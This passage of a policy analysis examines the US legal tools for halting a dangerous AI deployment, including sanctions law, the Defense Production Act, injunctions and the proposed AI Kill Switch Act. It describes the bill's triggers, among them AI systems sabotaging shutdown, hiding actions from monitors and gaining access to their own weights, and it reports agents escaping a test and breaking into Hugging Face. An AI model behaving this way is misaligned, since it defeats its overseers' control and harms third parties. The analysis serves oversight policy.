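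Operator F resembles the memorandum's foreign seller, and Operator D resembles the companies that Ball and Frazier discuss, so a reader can accept both views. The two views might still differ over an American laboratory with many foreign customers. A ban on foreign sales of unevaluated models could push such a laboratory into testing every model, which would come close to the mandatory vetting that Ball and Frazier think IEEPA cannot support.

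Neither source covers a model that is already disrupting hospitals. An emergency would make a judge more sympathetic to the government, but it would not create a foreign interest in Operator D's property.

### Other powers over Operator D

Export controls can apply to a company with no foreign owner, but a letter like the one Anthropic received in June would not restrict the deployment if Operator D's users and staff are all American. Commerce can also forbid Americans to support certain foreign activities, such as weapons programs and military intelligence, but running a model for American customers is not one of them. A letter from Commerce would be useful mainly for keeping the model's weights in the country.

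The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, is a more inventive route. It lets the government give its own contracts a priority rating, and a supplier must fill rated orders before others. According to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, some have suggested using this power to obtain cloud computing in a crisis. Officials could place a top-rated order for Cloud C's 8,000 accelerators to run backup systems for the hospitals, and Cloud C would have to take them from Operator D.

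This would displace Model M without banning it, but Operator D's own 4,000 accelerators would keep running. A judge might also ask why the hospitals needed exactly the machines Model M was using. During the Covid-19 pandemic, agencies used priority ratings to speed up production of masks and ventilators, not to stop anything. The government has not used its broader power to allocate materials and services since the Cold War. The Act's 2019 renewal ran only to September 2025, so officials would first have to check whether its powers are still in force. Ball and Frazier also doubt that the Act could support compulsory testing of AI models.

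Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closest to a power to switch off machines. After proclaiming a national emergency, the President may close or take over devices that emit radio waves between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz. Computer processors emit some radiation in that range. But the device must also be suitable as a navigational aid beyond five miles, because Congress was worried about enemy aircraft following radio signals, and AI accelerators in a data center are not. The memorandum calls using the provision this way completely unprecedented. Section 606(d) covers wired communications but requires war or the threat of war.

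A court injunction is probably the best option under current law. Hospitals could sue Operator D for negligence and ask for a temporary restraining order the same day. The federal computer-crime statute also lets hacking victims seek an injunction, but it excludes claims over negligently designed software. It is therefore better suited to a claim against the agents' builders than to one against a merely incompetent operator.

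The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, might have a better claim. It can act against a business practice likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. Patients can't avoid the outages, and continuing to serve the agents after a written warning has few benefits. In earlier settlements, the FTC has made companies delete models developed with illegally collected data. But most of its cases have concerned deception and data security, so a judge might hesitate to let it shut down a model.

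Someone who knowingly helps a defendant violate an injunction can be in contempt of court, so the plaintiffs should also deliver a copy of the injunction to Cloud C. Courts have stopped AI systems, but not often. Perez found 241 incidents of AI harm in which somebody stopped the system, and a court did so in 41 of them.

Officials can also ask a company to delay or stop a deployment. OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request, though it protested. On September 29 the President and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It recommends that each company have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and, as Perez notes, contains nothing about halting an AI system.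 If Operator D had signed the accord, the company's auditors might find the fault sooner, but nobody could use the accord to make the company stop.

Meanwhile, the government can help the hospitals even if it has no power over the operator. Ball and Frazier point to the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund, which can pay for threat detection, network protection and repairs once the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) finds that a serious incident is imminent.

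### Seven binding instruments out of forty

AI-specific laws do little to fill the gap. Of the seven binding instruments in Perez's survey, only the European Union's AI Act, the older of two Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law provide a way to stop a system while it is running. The other four are a California law on labeling AI content, two Chinese measures and the newer Korean act.

Even these three are limited. The EU requires a stop button or similar procedure in high-risk systems, but only the companies and people using a system can trigger it. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, but the recipient can refuse for good cause, and no single agency is responsible for such demands. Perez considers Vietnam's law the most complete national one. After a serious incident, developers and providers must repair, suspend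 or recall the system, and the authorities can also order a suspension.

California's law is the only American one among the seven. If a licensee changes a system so that it can no longer label its content as AI-made, the provider must revoke the license within 96 hours. The system continues to run for everyone else, which would not help a hospital in California.

None of the forty AI laws covers the servers, processors or power supply on which a model depends. Section 4 of the draft order covers the servers because it commands Cloud C directly. IEEPA, a sanctions law from 1977, is therefore more useful than the AI laws in this respect, but only if the operator is foreign.

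### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA's director, order American companies to limit or shut down their models. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on July 23. The Secretary would first have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would not require a foreign interest or a declared emergency.

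The bill applies only if the system used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others, for example through an API, and together with its affiliates must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts personal, academic and non-commercial uses.

These thresholds would probably exclude Operator D. It would reach $500 million only if its 3,000 customers each paid nearly $14,000 a month, instead of the $2,000 assumed earlier. A start-up that released its first model in March would also be outside the definition in June, because it would have had no revenue the year before. The Secretary could change the definitions by rule, but the bill gives the department 90 days for the first update, and a rule written during a crisis would come too late.

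The Secretary can issue an order after determining that one of four kinds of "covered incident" has occurred:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
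- It pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples include disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure, changing safety restrictions and gaining access to its own weights without permission.

An incident during red-teaming (attacks that testers simulate to find weaknesses) or other structured testing does not count. Two of the triggers are easy to meet, because hiding a single action from a monitor is enough even if nobody is harmed. It is less clear whether the hospital attacks meet a trigger. If the agents broke into the networks while pursuing a harmless task, the fourth trigger plainly applies. If the agents' builders told them to attack, Operator D could argue that the builders were operating the agents and that the model did what its operators intended. The government would answer that Operator D, the model's developer, did not intend the attacks.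 Congress could settle this by adding deliberate misuse to the list of triggers.

An order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The Secretary could tell the company to suspend certain accounts, cut off user access, stop the model from answering, or shut it down. When writing rules on what companies must be able to do, the department must also consider less drastic steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. That last step resembles License 3 in the draft order. The department must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

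The company would have to act "as soon as practicable", preserve the weights and operating records, notify users where possible, and confirm that it had carried out the order. Officials would then verify compliance by audit or inspection. The draft order's two-hour limit is stricter and easier to enforce. Companies would also have 15 days to report a covered incident. That is far too long for an emergency, so officials would have to learn of most crises from the victims.

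A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. This procedure would be open only to the company, so a hospital that lost a service it depended on could not use it.

Fines can reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. Both require notice and a chance for a hearing first. For a company just above the revenue threshold, 25 days of defiance could cost a full year's revenue from the system. The Attorney General could also ask a judge to enforce the law.

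The bill has two serious gaps. First, its orders go only to the company that runs the model, not to a cloud provider such as Cloud C, and Perez points out that none of its measures covers servers, processors or the power supply. If Operator D met the thresholds but ignored an order, officials would have to rely on fines and a lawsuit while the agents kept running. Second, the bill doesn't specify when an order ends or what the company has to prove before it can restart the model.

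### The critics and the sponsors

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the government could use such a law fast enough to stop a cyberattack. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he also warns that companies might meet the official standard and then stop competing on safety, and that American developers would carry a burden their Chinese rivals do not. He worries most that an official who can switch off an information service may be tempted to do so for political reasons. Congress abandoned a proposed "internet kill switch" in 2010 partly over similar fears about speech.

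The incident behind the bill supports Thierer's point about speed. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion before it knew where the agents came from, and OpenAI traced them to its own test four days later, so no federal order could have arrived in time. Anadolu Agency also noted that the incident might not have fallen under the bill, because it began during an evaluation.

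In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the bill's sponsors argue that nothing currently requires developers of powerful models to be able to intervene when a model behaves dangerously, and that graduated measures would let the government match its response to the danger. They also say that in June the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law". On competition, a supporter from the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, compares the bill to brakes, which let a car go faster safely.

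The June example is the sponsors' best answer to the fear of abuse, because it shows that the government has already taken an American company's models offline with no published evidence and no ruling on whether it acted lawfully. The bill would at least require a stated incident, a proportionate response, a report to Congress and a route to court. But those safeguards depend on the triggers, and the concealment trigger is loose enough that an official could find an excuse to use it against a company that had hurt nobody. Requiring actual or imminent serious harm would address much of Thierer's concern without weakening the bill in a case like Operator D's.

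Thierer's point about China is only partly right, because a foreign company that met the bill's thresholds could also be subject to an order. A foreign company with no American assets could ignore the fines, though. IEEPA would be the better tool against such a company, since it can cut off the company's American suppliers.

### The bills in Congress

The Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) has gained some support since July. By October 5 it had 11 cosponsors, nine Democrats and two Republicans, according to PolicyRisk, a site that tracks bills. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026). Lieu wants it passed in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress on January 3, 2027. That is unlikely because the bill is still in committee,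 and if it doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The bill's prospects in the House should improve in January, when Democrats will control the chamber. On November 18 they elected Lieu caucus chair, their fourth-highest House post, so he will then have a say in what the House takes up. The bill would still need to pass the Senate and get either the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

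It will also compete for attention with the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. That bill covers risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. These measures could give officials better evidence for a shutdown, but they would not stop a model by themselves.

The main dispute over the FRONTIER Act is about state law. As introduced, the bill would bar states from adding their own substantive obligations in those areas. Lieu opposes federal rules that states may not exceed, and he is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. On November 19, Trahan released an outline that would override only state laws with weaker protections. Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that she had not yet published the bill text, and it was unclear whether Obernolte would support the change.
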